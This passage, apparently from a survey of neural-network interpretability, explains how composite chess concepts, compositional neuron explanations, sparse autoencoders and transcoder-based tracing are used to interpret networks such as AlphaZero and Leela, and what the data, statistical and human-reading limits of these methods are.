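Even with enough computing power, a probe needs positions where the composite concept is true. In the chess study, the rarest yes-or-no concept had about 25,000 positive examples, drawn from 100,000 games.

Suppose four concepts are independent and each holds in 10 per cent of positions. All four then hold together in 1 in 10,000 positions (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), so finding 25,000 examples takes about 250 million positions. If a game contributes 80 positions (40 moves by each side), 100,000 games contain at most 8 million. These would supply 80,000 examples of a typical pair of concepts, 8,000 of a triple and 800 of a set of four.

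Chess concepts are rarely independent, so a combination can be much more or much less common than independence would predict. Every protected passed pawn is also a passed pawn, so the two concepts together are as common as the first alone. Two different captures can never both be the next move. On average, each concept added with "and" makes examples rarer.

Using fewer examples would risk overfitting. A probe on one block has 16,384 weights, so with only 800 positive and 800 negative positions it could fit almost any labels perfectly, including random ones. Penalizing large weights reduces this problem but doesn't make up for the lack of varied examples. The Chess960 study had the same problem, with about 32 positive training examples per concept.

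Chess programs could generate more games. About 3 million games would contain the 250 million positions, which is feasible, but sets of five concepts would need ten times as many, and games between programs differ from human games. The Hex researchers avoided the shortage by constructing their own positions, 2,500 boards for each concept. This is harder to do well in chess, because a position with four chosen properties and otherwise random pieces may be unlike any the network was trained on. A poor probe score could then mean either that the network lacks the composite concept or only that the positions are unusual.

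### Matches by chance

Testing millions of composites also produces meaningless matches. Suppose a unit in the network is active in some of 20 positions and inactive in the rest, and an analyst searches for a composite with the same pattern. If the composites' values were fair coin tosses, each composite would have a 1 in 2²⁰ (1 in 1,048,576) chance of matching the unit in all 20 positions. Among the 2,027,680 triples with negation, about two would match by chance.

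For composites that are true in about half of all positions, using 40 positions instead of 20 makes a perfect match by luck extremely unlikely. But if a composite is true in only 1 of 10,000 positions, a collection of 1,000 will usually contain no example of it. The composite then can't be distinguished from thousands of others that are also false in all 1,000 positions.

Formulas that nearly duplicate the correct one are harder to rule out than formulas that fit by chance. If a unit responds to "A and B", then "A and B and not C" will fit almost as well whenever C is rare, and with 116 concepts there are 114 candidates for C. Telling the two formulas apart requires positions where A, B and C are all true, and these are especially rare.

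Statisticians can correct for the number of tests. The simplest correction divides the accepted risk of a false match by that number, so a 5 per cent risk spread over 253,460 triples leaves about 1 in 5 million for each. Each composite then requires much stronger evidence, and so more examples. A less strict method limits the expected share of false matches among those the analyst accepts. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) applies this method to features that an algorithm has found in a network, using "knockoffs". These are artificial copies that preserve the correlations between features but have no connection of their own to the outcome. To count as real, a feature must be more strongly related to the outcome than its copy is.

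Even single concepts can give unstable matches. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) labelled 123 neurons of an image network with the best-matching concept, once using each of two photo collections. The two labels were very different for 60 of the neurons. One neuron was labelled "pool table" using the first collection and "horse" using the second. Some of these neurons may respond to several things, but combining concepts creates many more candidate labels, and so more chances for the best match to depend on the collection.

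### How many concepts a person can use

Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested how many concepts people can work with. They recruited 125 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk and asked them to guess how a network had classified photographs of scenes. Three groups saw explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and a fourth saw ten example images for each type of scene instead.

Each participant worked through ten photographs. In the groups with concepts, participants marked the concepts they could see, and the interface used a weighted sum of their answers to score each of four scene types. They then chose the type they thought the network had predicted. Random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

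| Explanation | Median time per photograph | Concepts recognised, of those present | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| example images | 11.6 seconds | – | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last column shows how often the scores calculated from the participants' answers gave the network's prediction. The test favoured the explanations because the researchers used only photographs for which correct answers would have led to the right prediction.

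In the second part, participants chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts. Bar charts showed how often each explanation agreed with the network. Most participants (82 per cent) chose explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6 per cent chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using fewer than 32 concepts, whereas existing methods used hundreds or more than a thousand.

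The figure of 32 is uncertain, because the scores predicted the network's choice almost equally well with 8 and with 32 concepts, and no one was given 64. The evidence for an upper limit is that people recognised fewer of the concepts as the list grew, took longer and preferred shorter lists. They also spent less time on each concept, about 1.4 seconds with 32 concepts compared with 2.2 seconds with 8, so they may have missed some because they rushed.

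The participants also had little experience with machine learning, and Ramaswamy and colleagues expect that developers might accept longer explanations. A strong chess player would recognise a bishop pair much faster than a layperson finds a small object in a photograph. But the lists in chess are far too long for any plausible adjustment for these differences to be enough. At 1.4 seconds each, checking 116 concepts in one position takes almost three minutes, and checking 253,460 triples takes more than four days without a break.

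Chess masters seem to be an exception to such limits. In 1973, Simon and Gilmartin estimated that a master knows about 50,000 "chunks", groups of pieces that recur in games. This is similar to the number of words a college-educated person knows. The estimate is more than seven times the number of pairs from the list of 116 concepts, and about a fifth of the number of triples.

The estimate comes from experiments on memory. Masters who see a position from an unfamiliar game for a few seconds can put about 93 per cent of its roughly 25 pieces back on the right squares. Short-term memory holds only around half a dozen items, so each item must stand for several pieces. Simon and Gilmartin wrote a program that recalls positions by recognising stored groups of pieces, or chunks. It performed about as well as a good amateur, and they estimated how many chunks it would need to match a master. The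 psychologist Dennis Holding later disputed the result. The number of chunks depends heavily on whether the same formation is counted once or separately for each place it can occupy on the board.

A chunk is also much more specific than a concept. A castled king behind three pawns is one chunk, and the same king with the h-pawn one square further forward may be another, but a single concept of king safety covers both. More importantly, after years of practice, a master who sees a position recalls a few relevant chunks without checking all 50,000 one by one. So the estimate shows that people can store a very large vocabulary of patterns, but not that they can use an explanation that lists thousands of them at once.

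### Weighted sums

Some ways of combining concepts add no entries to the list. For example, a weighted sum of all 116 concepts has only 116 weights and a constant. If networks combined concepts only through weighted sums, the counts above would hardly matter.

"A and B" behaves differently. Suppose A and B are independent and each holds in a share p of positions. The best prediction of "A and B" by a weighted sum is p × A + p × B − p², and its score is

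r² = 2p / (1 + p)

At p = 0.5 the score is 0.67, the same as for "attacked and not defended". At p = 0.1 it is only 0.18, and the weighted sum predicts 0.19 when both concepts hold, although the correct value is 1. For three concepts that each hold in 10 per cent of positions, the score falls to about 0.03. Weighted sums therefore fit rare composites worst, which may partly explain the poor fit of Stockfish's "threats" function.

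A cut-off would still turn the sum into the right yes-or-no answer every time, but this would make the probe less informative, because it could detect "A and B" perfectly in a network that represents A and B separately and never combines them. To find out whether the network gives extra weight to the combination, the analyst has to look at the network's output, and a formula for that output would miss most of the effect if it had no separate term for "A and B". Including such a term for every pair adds 6,670 weights.

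Research on language models also provides some evidence against simple addition. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) studies the sets of features that are active for a given text, found with sparse autoencoders (small networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few features). If meaning were additive, a small change in a text's meaning should produce a correspondingly small change in the set. This held for a toy model with artificial inputs, but with ordinary text the changes in the set did not match the changes in meaning that people see. The paper calls part of its evidence preliminary, and the mismatch could come from the autoencoders rather than the language models. The paper does not study chess networks directly, but its results are a reason not to assume that those networks combine concepts only by adding them.

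### Using few of the possible combinations

A network may use only a small share of the possible composites. *Position* (2025) recommends sparse autoencoders for discovering unknown concepts and describes the assumption behind them, which is that a dataset may span many concepts while a single example often contains very few. If 12 of the 116 chess concepts are true in a position, they form only 66 pairs, 220 triples and 495 sets of four, which is few enough to test.

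Allowing negation removes this saving. Any three concepts can be combined in eight ways, with or without "not" on each, and exactly one of the eight is true in a given position. So in every position, 253,460 of the 2,027,680 triples with negation are true, however few of the plain concepts hold. Most of these are of no interest, such as "no check, no fork and no pinned rook", but an undefended piece is important because it lacks a defender, so an analyst would need a rule for deciding which absences matter.

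The size of the network also limits what it can represent. AlphaZero's 20 blocks have 256 channels each, or 5,120 in total. If each channel stood for a single composite, the network could represent only about 2 per cent of the plain triples. Under the superposition hypothesis, however, networks can represent more features than they have neurons by using overlapping directions. Zhang and colleagues derive limits on which concepts single neurons and groups of neurons can represent, so some limit exists even when concepts share neurons.

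We can know that the list of composites is short without knowing which composites are on it. Training selects them because they help predict moves and results, so they may not be the ones a person would try first, as the ring in Go showed. The short list saves work only if we have a method that starts from the network and traces the combinations that occur in it.

### One name for several parts

Chess players already name long combinations, which gives them one thing to remember instead of several. For example, one of the 116 concepts is true when a side has a passed pawn on the a- or h-file *and* a bishop that moves on squares of the same colour as that pawn's promotion square. Players call this having the "right" bishop. They have a name for it because with the other bishop, a lone king that reaches the corner can usually hold a draw.

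Research on memory suggests that experts benefit greatly from such units. *Expert Chess Memory* repeated the earlier chunking experiments with a new group of masters and found that they used substantially larger chunks than the single master in the original study. To explain this, it extended chunking theory with "templates", large structures in long-term memory. A master may therefore grasp a composite of ten parts as easily as a beginner grasps a single part.

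Naming a combination of concepts makes a result easier to read once someone has found it, but names are limited as a way to explain a network. Existing names cover the combinations that matter in human play, and a new name helps only people who have learned it. Names also make the search longer, because each named combination becomes another entry that can combine with the rest. Ten new names would raise the list from 116 to 126 concepts and the number of triples from 253,460 to 325,500.

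### Guided search

A program can search for good combinations of concepts without testing all of them. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, did this for an image network that recognises types of scene. An earlier method, Network Dissection, had labelled each neuron with the one concept that matched it best. Mu and Andreas instead searched for logical formulas built from a set of 1,105 concepts using AND, OR and NOT.

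They considered a neuron active wherever its activation was in its top 0.5 per cent, and measured how well a formula matched these places by

IoU = (places where the neuron is active and the formula is true) / (places where at least one of these holds)

IoU (intersection over union) is the number of places where a neuron is active and a concept is present, divided by the number where at least one of these is true. One neuron in their paper matches "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the neuron is active at 100 places. Water covers 200 places, including 60 of the active ones, so the IoU is 60 / 240 = 0.25. Adding "OR river" includes 40 more places, 20 of them active, and raises the IoU to 80 / 260, or about 0.31. Adding "AND NOT blue" removes 130 places, only 5 of them active, and raises the IoU to 75 / 135, or about 0.56.

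The program finds such formulas by beam search. It scores all single concepts and keeps the ten best. It then extends each of these with every other concept and every connective, scores the results, and again keeps the ten best. With three connectives (AND, OR and AND NOT), it tests about 33,000 formulas per round, or about 300,000 to reach a length of ten concepts. There are around 5 × 10³⁴ possible formulas of that length.

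The average IoU rose 68 per cent, from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas with up to ten. One neuron had the single-concept label "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. Its IoU was 0.12 with three concepts and 0.17 with ten. The ten-concept formula lists eight kinds of sports ground and excludes football fields and railings, so the neuron seems to respond to sports grounds in general, other than football fields.

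Even so, an average IoU of 0.099 means that a neuron and its formula coincide, on average, in less than a tenth of the places where either applies. Longer formulas can also fit better just because the search has more options, so a rising IoU is weak evidence that the neuron represents the added concepts. In a second network, which predicted whether one sentence follows from another, the IoU was still rising beyond 30 concepts.

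Long formulas are also hard to read. Mu and Andreas inspected the ten-concept formulas for 128 neurons by hand and judged that 88 neurons had learned a meaningful combination. The other 40 responded to at least some unrelated things. For 28 of the 88, the words in the formula had no obvious connection. For example, one neuron matched "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", and a person had to look at the images to see that it detects vertical rails. The list had no concept for vertical rails, so the search combined three objects that have them, which made the formula longer and harder to understand.

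Some formulas did predict how the network would behave. The neuron for water that isn't blue contributes to the classification "swimming hole", and when the researchers coloured the water blue in a photograph of one, the network changed its answer to "grotto". This test is better evidence than a high IoU because it checks a consequence of the formula on an altered image. Singh and colleagues used a related kind of search to fit decision trees to Othello neurons, adding one question at a time. Those trees also became more convincing when the researchers switched off the matching neurons.

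Beam search can miss the best formula because it never returns to a combination it has dropped. Two concepts, A and B, might each match a neuron poorly even though the formula "A and B" matches it well. If neither is among the ten best single concepts, the search may never try them together. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, developed a search that always finds the best formula up to a given length. For each partial formula, it calculates the highest and lowest IoU that any extension could reach. If the highest is below the IoU that another formula is sure to reach, the search discards the partial formula and all its extensions.

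They count n_oᵏ⁻¹ × n × (n − 1) × … × (n − k + 1) formulas with k concepts, where n is the number of concepts in the list and n_o is the number of connectives. For the 116 chess concepts, three connectives and k = 3, this gives 9 × 1,520,760, or about 13.7 million. The count is higher than the earlier ones partly because it includes the same concepts in different orders. Some of these formulas differ in meaning, such as "(A or B) and C" and "(A and C) or B", but others are duplicates, such as "A and B" and "B and A".

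With formulas of up to three concepts, the guaranteed search took an average of 91 seconds per neuron on a set of 847 concepts that never overlap. On a set of 1,198 concepts that often overlap, it averaged about 96 minutes, and ordinary beam search took about as long. Chess concepts overlap in nearly every position, which would slow the search, but the list of chess concepts is only a tenth as long.

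On the overlapping set, beam search failed to find the best formula for 9, 23 and 39 per cent of the neurons in three image networks. The best formulas fit only slightly better. In the first network, they raised the average IoU of the affected neurons from 0.073 to 0.077. Beam search therefore finds formulas that fit almost as well as possible, so the low fit must come mostly from the concepts, the limit on length or the neurons themselves.

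Formulas that fit a neuron almost equally well can still differ in meaning. For one neuron, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", and the guaranteed search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit". The formulas disagree about a ball pit in a dining room, but none of the photographs show one, so both have the same IoU. Deciding between them requires a new photograph of such a scene, rather than more computation.

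*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) describes a further extension that removes the fixed list. The analyst can name any concept, and a second model marks where it appears in each image. Someone who suspected vertical rails could add them. The explanation depends on how well the second model recognises the concept, and the analyst still has to think of it.

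### Which limit comes first

On these numbers, a person who has to read the whole list reaches a limit first, then data run short, and computation runs out last. The 116 single concepts are already more than three times the maximum of 32 that Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend. If each concept holds in a tenth of positions, 100,000 games supply enough examples for pairs but only about a third of the 25,000 needed for triples. A large group of computers could fit probes for all the sets of four.

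Data become the first limit when a program does the searching and a person reads only the winning formula. A formula of three concepts is easy to read, and a search through 13.7 million candidates is feasible, but identifying the right formula requires positions that separate it from its close rivals. Buying more computers makes this harder, because a wider search finds more rivals without adding positions.

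How much a person can read becomes the limit again when the aim is to explain the whole network instead of one neuron. When formulas could be ten concepts long, all 512 neurons in the layer that Mu and Andreas studied had different formulas, so a person would have to read as many as 5,120 concepts for that layer alone. Describing each of AlphaZero's 5,120 channels with three concepts would take 15,360 concepts. A player who wants to know why AlphaZero sacrificed a knight needs the few concepts that mattered for that move.

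## Features found without a human list, and how they combine in one move

A search through formulas can only return combinations of the concepts on its list. Other methods use an algorithm to split the activations into recurring parts, called features, which people then try to name. A feature may be a single concept, a composite concept, or something no chess player has a word for.

### Splitting AlphaZero's activations into factors

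McGrath and colleagues made an early attempt to find features without a human list, using non-negative matrix factorisation. After each block, AlphaZero's network holds 256 numbers for every square, none of them negative. The method finds a few patterns of 256 numbers, called factors, and represents each square's activations as a weighted sum of them. The factors and weights can't be negative either, so factors can't cancel each other out.

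The following invented example has three channels instead of 256, and two factors, (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3):

| Square | Activations | Weight of factor 1 | Weight of factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d4 | 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| e4 | 0, 2, 6 | 0 | 2 |
| f4 | 2, 2, 3 | 1 | 1 |

The algorithm starts with only the activations. It finds the factors and weights that minimise the squared differences between the weighted sums and the real activations. Using 10,000 positions, McGrath and colleagues fitted 36 factors to each of the twenty blocks, or 720 in total. To interpret a factor, they drew its weights on the board for 50 random positions and looked for what the marked squares had in common.

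Some factors were easy to understand. One in the first block marks squares that the player's pieces can reach diagonally. It shows only moves of up to three squares, which is consistent with the network needing several blocks to compute longer ones. A factor in the third block counts how many of the opponent's pieces can move to each square, which would help the network work out exchanges.

Most factors in the later blocks remain unexplained. McGrath and colleagues suggest that 36 may be the wrong number of factors, that the activations stored for a square may no longer describe that square, or that some factors are too complex to understand without the earlier ones they build on. They consider even the clear interpretations provisional until someone tests them quantitatively, preferably by changing the input.

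Single channels are not reliable units either. The researchers followed some of the channels for the e4 square through all twenty blocks. One responds to opposing pawns in the centre throughout. Another responds first to an enemy bishop in the centre, then to an enemy pawn on e4, and finally to a knight on c3 that attacks e4.

If a block represents hundreds of things, 36 factors have to mix some of them together. Sparse autoencoders avoid this by learning thousands of features and using only a few at a time.

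### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder learns to copy activations through a bottleneck. Its encoder turns a vector of activations **x** into a longer list of feature activations **f**:

**f** = ReLU(W_e(**x** − **b**_d) + **b**_e)

W_e contains the encoder's weights, and **b**_d and **b**_e are constants. ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, so each feature is either off or active to some positive degree. The decoder then rebuilds the activations:

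**x̂** = W_d **f** + **b**_d

Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature, and together these directions form the dictionary. Training minimises

‖**x** − **x̂**‖ + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first part penalises a poor copy. The second penalises active features, and λ sets how strongly. No human labels enter the formula.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, and the dictionary has three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rewrite the activations (3, 4) as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third. Both match the activations exactly, but the penalty is 7λ for the first version and 5λ for the second, so training favours the single feature.

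If the first direction stands for a passed rook's pawn and the second for a bishop of the matching colour, the third stands for having both. A large enough dictionary will therefore tend to give common combinations their own entries, much as chess players gave this one a name, the "right" bishop. This can save an analyst from guessing which combinations the network uses, but it also makes it harder to distinguish a combination from its parts.

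### Human concepts as an answer key

Dictionaries are hard to evaluate because nobody knows which features a network really has. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used board games to get around this. They trained over 500 autoencoders on Othello-GPT and as many on a chess model of the same design, which had learned from the written moves of 16 million human games. Neither model's input includes the board, but linear probes can read it from the activations.

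For chess, the researchers listed 768 yes-or-no properties of the board, one for each of the twelve kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares, such as "there is a white knight on f3". For Othello, they listed 128. They used these lists as the answer key and scored each dictionary in two ways.

*Coverage* measures whether single features match single properties. The match is an F1 score, which combines precision (how often the property holds when the feature is active) with recall (how often the feature is active when the property holds):

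F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For every property, the researchers took the F1 score of the best-matching feature, and then averaged these scores over all the properties.

*Board reconstruction* uses several features together to recover the board. The researchers used 1,000 games to find every feature with a precision of at least 0.95 for some property. On another 1,000 games, they predicted a piece on a square whenever any feature for that piece and square was active, and calculated the F1 score of the resulting board.

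| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder on a network with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The random network shows that the scores depend on what the models learned. The gap between coverage and reconstruction probably reflects features that are narrower than the properties on the list. Suppose a feature is active exactly when White has both a knight on f3 and a king on g1, which is true in 40 per cent of the positions with a knight on f3. Its precision for the knight is 1 and its recall is 0.4, so its F1 score is 0.57. A few more such features could cover the remaining positions, and the reconstruction would then be almost perfect.

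The probes did better on both measures, but they had trained on the correct answers. Karvonen and colleagues take the difference as a sign that autoencoders miss some of the information in the network.

They also found features for more tactical ideas by inspecting the dictionaries. One is active when a rook threatens a queen, wherever the two pieces stand, and another when a move blocks a diagonal check and leaves the blocking piece pinned. Many other features only reflected surface details of the written moves. The interpretable features usually described the board from the viewpoint of the player to move, as in the work of Nanda and colleagues.

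The scoring still relies on a human list, so a feature for an idea that no one listed adds nothing to the score, however important it is to the model. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also note that a good score doesn't show how to use the features to explain a model's behaviour.

In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) later applied similar scoring to an agent trained partly by reward. The agent is a small transformer that sorts shapes into four buckets under one of two hidden rules and is told only whether each move was accepted. For each concept, they grouped the features that had a precision of at least 0.8. At least one feature in the group was active in 78.5 per cent of the decisions involving a given shape and in every decision involving a given bucket.

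The second result is less impressive than it sounds. When any feature in a bucket's group was active, the agent chose that bucket only 51.3 per cent of the time, because the false alarms of many features add up. The researchers had also trained the autoencoder to predict the agent's actions, which include the choice of bucket. Some single features did have a clear meaning, though. One already combines shape, bucket and time, since it marks decisions at the start of an episode where the agent tries a circle in bucket 1. That guess is right about half the time.

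The larger change since 2024 is that researchers now apply sparse dictionaries to the steps of a network's computation as well as to its stored activations. In chess, this lets them trace the computation behind a single move in a strong network.

### Look-ahead inside Leela

Newer versions of Leela Chess Zero still learn through self-play, but their networks are transformers that keep a separate vector of activations for each square. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues used this design to test whether the policy network considers future moves without search.

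"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" reports that, in tactical puzzles, activations on the squares of future moves had an unusually large effect on the move chosen by the chess network Leela. It also identifies attention heads that carry information between the squares of later and earlier moves. In positions where Leela sees a single best line, a simple probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy. The effect on Leela's choice is stronger evidence of look-ahead than the probe's accuracy.

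Cruz (2025) extends this work in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and reports that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. The look-ahead behaviour varies greatly with the position, and the network seems to process several lines of play instead of just one.

In these studies, the researchers set out to test one idea, look-ahead. They didn't try to find everything that contributed to a move.

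### One move from features to output

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) attempted this for BT4, a Leela network. Without search, BT4 won all five games against a player rated above 2100, and solved 99.6 per cent of a set of mate-in-one puzzles and 70.7 per cent of a set of mate-in-five puzzles.

BT4 has 15 layers, each with two modules. The attention module moves information between squares, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each square separately. Lin and colleagues used activations from Lichess games to train a sparse substitute for every module.

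A *transcoder* substitutes for an MLP. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it uses the MLP's input to approximate the MLP's output. For each square, it computes 16,384 feature activations, sets all but the 30 largest to zero, and adds up the output directions of those 30 features. Its features therefore describe a step of the computation, rather than the numbers stored at one point as an autoencoder's features do.

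The substitute for attention is *low-rank sparse attention*, or Lorsa. Each Lorsa feature carries a single number between squares, so if a feature is active on h7, an analyst can check how much each of the 64 squares contributed to its value.

The dictionary has 16,384 features for each of the 30 modules, or 491,520 in total. In any one position, each module has 30 active features on each of the 64 squares. That makes 57,600 active features across all modules, counting a feature once for every square where it is active.

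To find out which of them matter for a move, the researchers change the activations **h** of the running network:

**h**′ = **h** + α · a · **w**

Here a is the feature's activation and **w** is its output direction. Setting α to −1 removes the feature's contribution. The researchers record how much this changes the probability of the move, and keep the 200 features with the largest influence. They then remove these features again and draw a link wherever a later one changes by more than 10 per cent. The resulting diagram, which they call a reasoning pathway, shows the features that led to the move.

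In the main example, White can give checkmate at once by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen from h3, supported by a bishop on d3. Black's rook on f7 would defend h7, but Black's knight on g7 blocks it. The network gives the mating move a probability of only 28.8 per cent, compared with 35.8 per cent for capturing the knight with a pawn and 26.1 per cent for a queen capture on d7.

Lin and colleagues found three Lorsa features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, that carry information from the bishop's square to h7. Another feature marks squares that an opponent's rook covers along its rank. It is active on g7 but not on h7, which correctly reflects that the knight blocks the rook. These interventions changed the probability of the mating move:

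| Change | Probability of the mating move |
|---|---|
| none | 28.8% |
| stop the three features from carrying information from d3 to h7 | 23.4% |
| push the three features with α = −2 | 0.7% |
| copy "covered by the opponent's rook" from g7 to h7 | 9.3% |
| take White's pawn on g2 off the board | 91.7% |
| remove the feature "own pawn" on g2 | 90.6% |

The second and third rows differ so much partly because an α of −2 subtracts a feature's contribution twice, when once would remove it. This leaves the activations pointing the opposite way. The fall to 0.7 per cent shows that the move is sensitive to this direction, but the smaller fall is a better estimate of what the three features contribute. The researchers say that losing one layer's copy of the information matters little because several layers hold similar information.

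Copying the rook feature had effects that make sense in chess. The network treated h7 as defended, and two features disappeared from that square: one for queen checks supported along a diagonal and one for the knight blocking the rook. A later feature that marks squares where the queen can give mate became 31.5 per cent weaker.

The network seems to use a composite concept here, that the bishop supports h7 *and* the rook does *not* defend it. A weighted sum would also fall when either part changes, so the probabilities alone can't establish that the network computes an "and". The complete disappearance of the later features is better evidence, because a sum would normally shrink without reaching zero. However, each module keeps only 30 features per square, so stronger features may have displaced these.

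The pawn on g2 plays no part in the mate, but the network finds the move easily when the pawn is removed. Removing the pawn's feature instead has almost the same effect, which is good evidence that the feature represents the pawn. However, the feature is in the first layer, very close to the input, where features are easiest to interpret correctly.

Explaining why the pawn matters is harder. Lin and colleagues argue that the pawn makes White's queen and king seem secure, so the network plays too cautiously, which they call "defensive fixation". Removing the pawn's feature weakened a feature for queen exchanges by 37 per cent. But suppressing the exchange feature directly (α = −2) raised the mating move by only 3.62 points, compared with about 62 points for removing the pawn's feature. How the pawn affects the move therefore remains mostly unexplained.

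The proposed cause is consistent with other work on Leela. Sandmann and colleagues found that late layers favour safe play. They also repeated the analyses of Jenner and colleagues on puzzles where the network drops a winning move, and concluded that learned preferences override look-ahead. Since BT4 misses very few mates in one, the main example helps explain an unusual mistake more than typical play.

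In a second example, White sacrifices a knight on g6 with check and mates on the next move with a rook on h4. In the pathway for the sacrifice, features for the rook's attack are active on h4, and later features carry this information back to g6. The network also represents that a black pawn can capture on g6. For this move at least, something in the network resembles a player's reason for the sacrifice, which is that taking the knight allows mate.

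In another position, a quieter sacrifice on e5 is the only move that keeps White's advantage, and BT4 gives it 42.7 per cent. The pathway includes a future queen check on f7 and the opening of the d-file for a rook. It doesn't explicitly include how White's knights work together, so the explanation is incomplete even as a list of human reasons.

### Names and missing pieces

People gave the features their names. They looked at the squares where a feature is most active, guessed what it represents, and wrote a rule that a program could check. A table of 21 checked features includes these:

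| Feature | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| opponent's knight | 100% | 100% |
| pawn can capture an opponent's piece | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| square covered along a rank by an opponent's rook | 99.3% | 23.8% |
| square where the queen or a rook could give mate | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| check that costs a rook or queen | 71.5% | 11.6% |

The names fit the simplest features nearly perfectly, but not the tactical ones. The feature for a costly check is active in only about one in nine of the cases its rule describes. The rule probably leaves out some of the feature's conditions. Lin and colleagues also explain the mismatch by saying that the rules are coarser than the features. Finding the missing conditions would require searching through combinations, as Mu and Andreas did for neurons.

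Three chess players also rated, from 1 to 5, how consistently each type of unit responds to one thing. Transcoder features averaged 4.15 and Lorsa features 3.73, compared with 2.05 for ordinary MLP neurons, so the dictionary's features are easier to interpret than the neurons.

Each substitute explains more than 60 per cent of the variance in its module's output, with lower values for attention in the middle layers. These figures apply to one module at a time. If all 30 substitutes replaced the original modules, each would pass slightly wrong input to the next, and the errors could build up. The interventions avoid this problem because the original network keeps running. They are evidence that the network uses some features, but they can't show whether the features would be enough to reproduce its moves.

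### Combinations that occur and combinations that are possible

An analyst who starts from a list of human concepts has to combine them before knowing which combinations matter. A dictionary of 491,520 features allows far more combinations, including about 121 billion pairs, but tracing doesn't require listing them. It takes one run of the network for each of the 57,600 active features, plus 200 runs to measure how the selected features affect each other. The work therefore grows with the number of active features, not the number of possible combinations. Many useful composites, such as a queen check supported along a diagonal, also appear as single features in the dictionary, without anyone having to think of them in advance.

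This avoids guessing combinations, but it depends on testing features one at a time. Suppose two features carry the same information and either is enough to produce the move. Removing only one doesn't change the move, so both look unimportant. The bishop features on h7 come close to this case. Testing every pair of active features would catch such backups, but the number of combinations again grows quickly. A single position would take about 1.7 billion runs for pairs and far more for triples.

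Each explanation also covers only one move. Lin and colleagues compared the 100 most influential features for each of the network's top two moves in many positions. The overlap, measured as shared features divided by all features in either set, averaged 7.05 per cent, or about 13 shared features out of 100. When the network strongly preferred one move, the overlap was only 1.63 per cent. An explanation of one move is therefore little help in explaining another, even in the same position.

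The dictionary also has far too many features for people to name. At five minutes per feature (an invented figure), naming all 491,520 would take one person about 20 working years. According to Lin and colleagues, language models can't yet name features reliably, even when given the board and the active squares. An analyst only has to name the features in the pathway being studied, and many of them are easier to understand there than in isolation. But 200 features is still more than six times the limit of 32 that Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend, so the researchers merge related features into groups before they draw the diagram. Deciding which features are related again takes a person who knows chess.

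The method also does not remove the human list entirely. A feature enters the table of checked features only if someone can write a rule for it, so a player can describe everything in that table. The researchers hope to find ideas that differ from human ones, and these may be among the features they could not interpret. The activations do not distinguish a new idea from an error in the substitute module's copying.

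### Whether the features belong to the network

All of this assumes that the dictionary describes parts the network has. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) dispute a strong version of that assumption, that a dictionary can be the unique and complete list of a network's smallest features. They trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of a first and found that features in large dictionaries often split into combinations of features from smaller ones. They used another technique to show that dictionaries can also be incomplete.

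The example with the activations (3, 4) suggests one reason. The penalty is lower when a common combination has its own entry, so a larger dictionary will contain more composites. A count such as "200 features took part in this move" therefore depends partly on the dictionary and could change with its size. The best reply comes from Leask and colleagues, who say that the features may still be useful and that researchers can choose a dictionary's size to suit the task. Chess players similarly treat the "right" bishop as one idea in an endgame and as two when teaching a beginner.

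A more damaging criticism is that dictionaries can score well without learning much. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, four types of autoencoder each explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

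The closed ring that defeats KataGo is rare in ordinary play, so this bias makes a dictionary especially likely to miss any feature for it.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained dictionaries on real language models while keeping every feature's direction close to a random starting point. These did almost as well as ordinary ones:

| Test | Ordinary dictionary | Dictionary kept near random directions |
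|---|---|---|
| variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| a language model can describe when features are active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| single features identify a concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| editing features changes one fact and leaves others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

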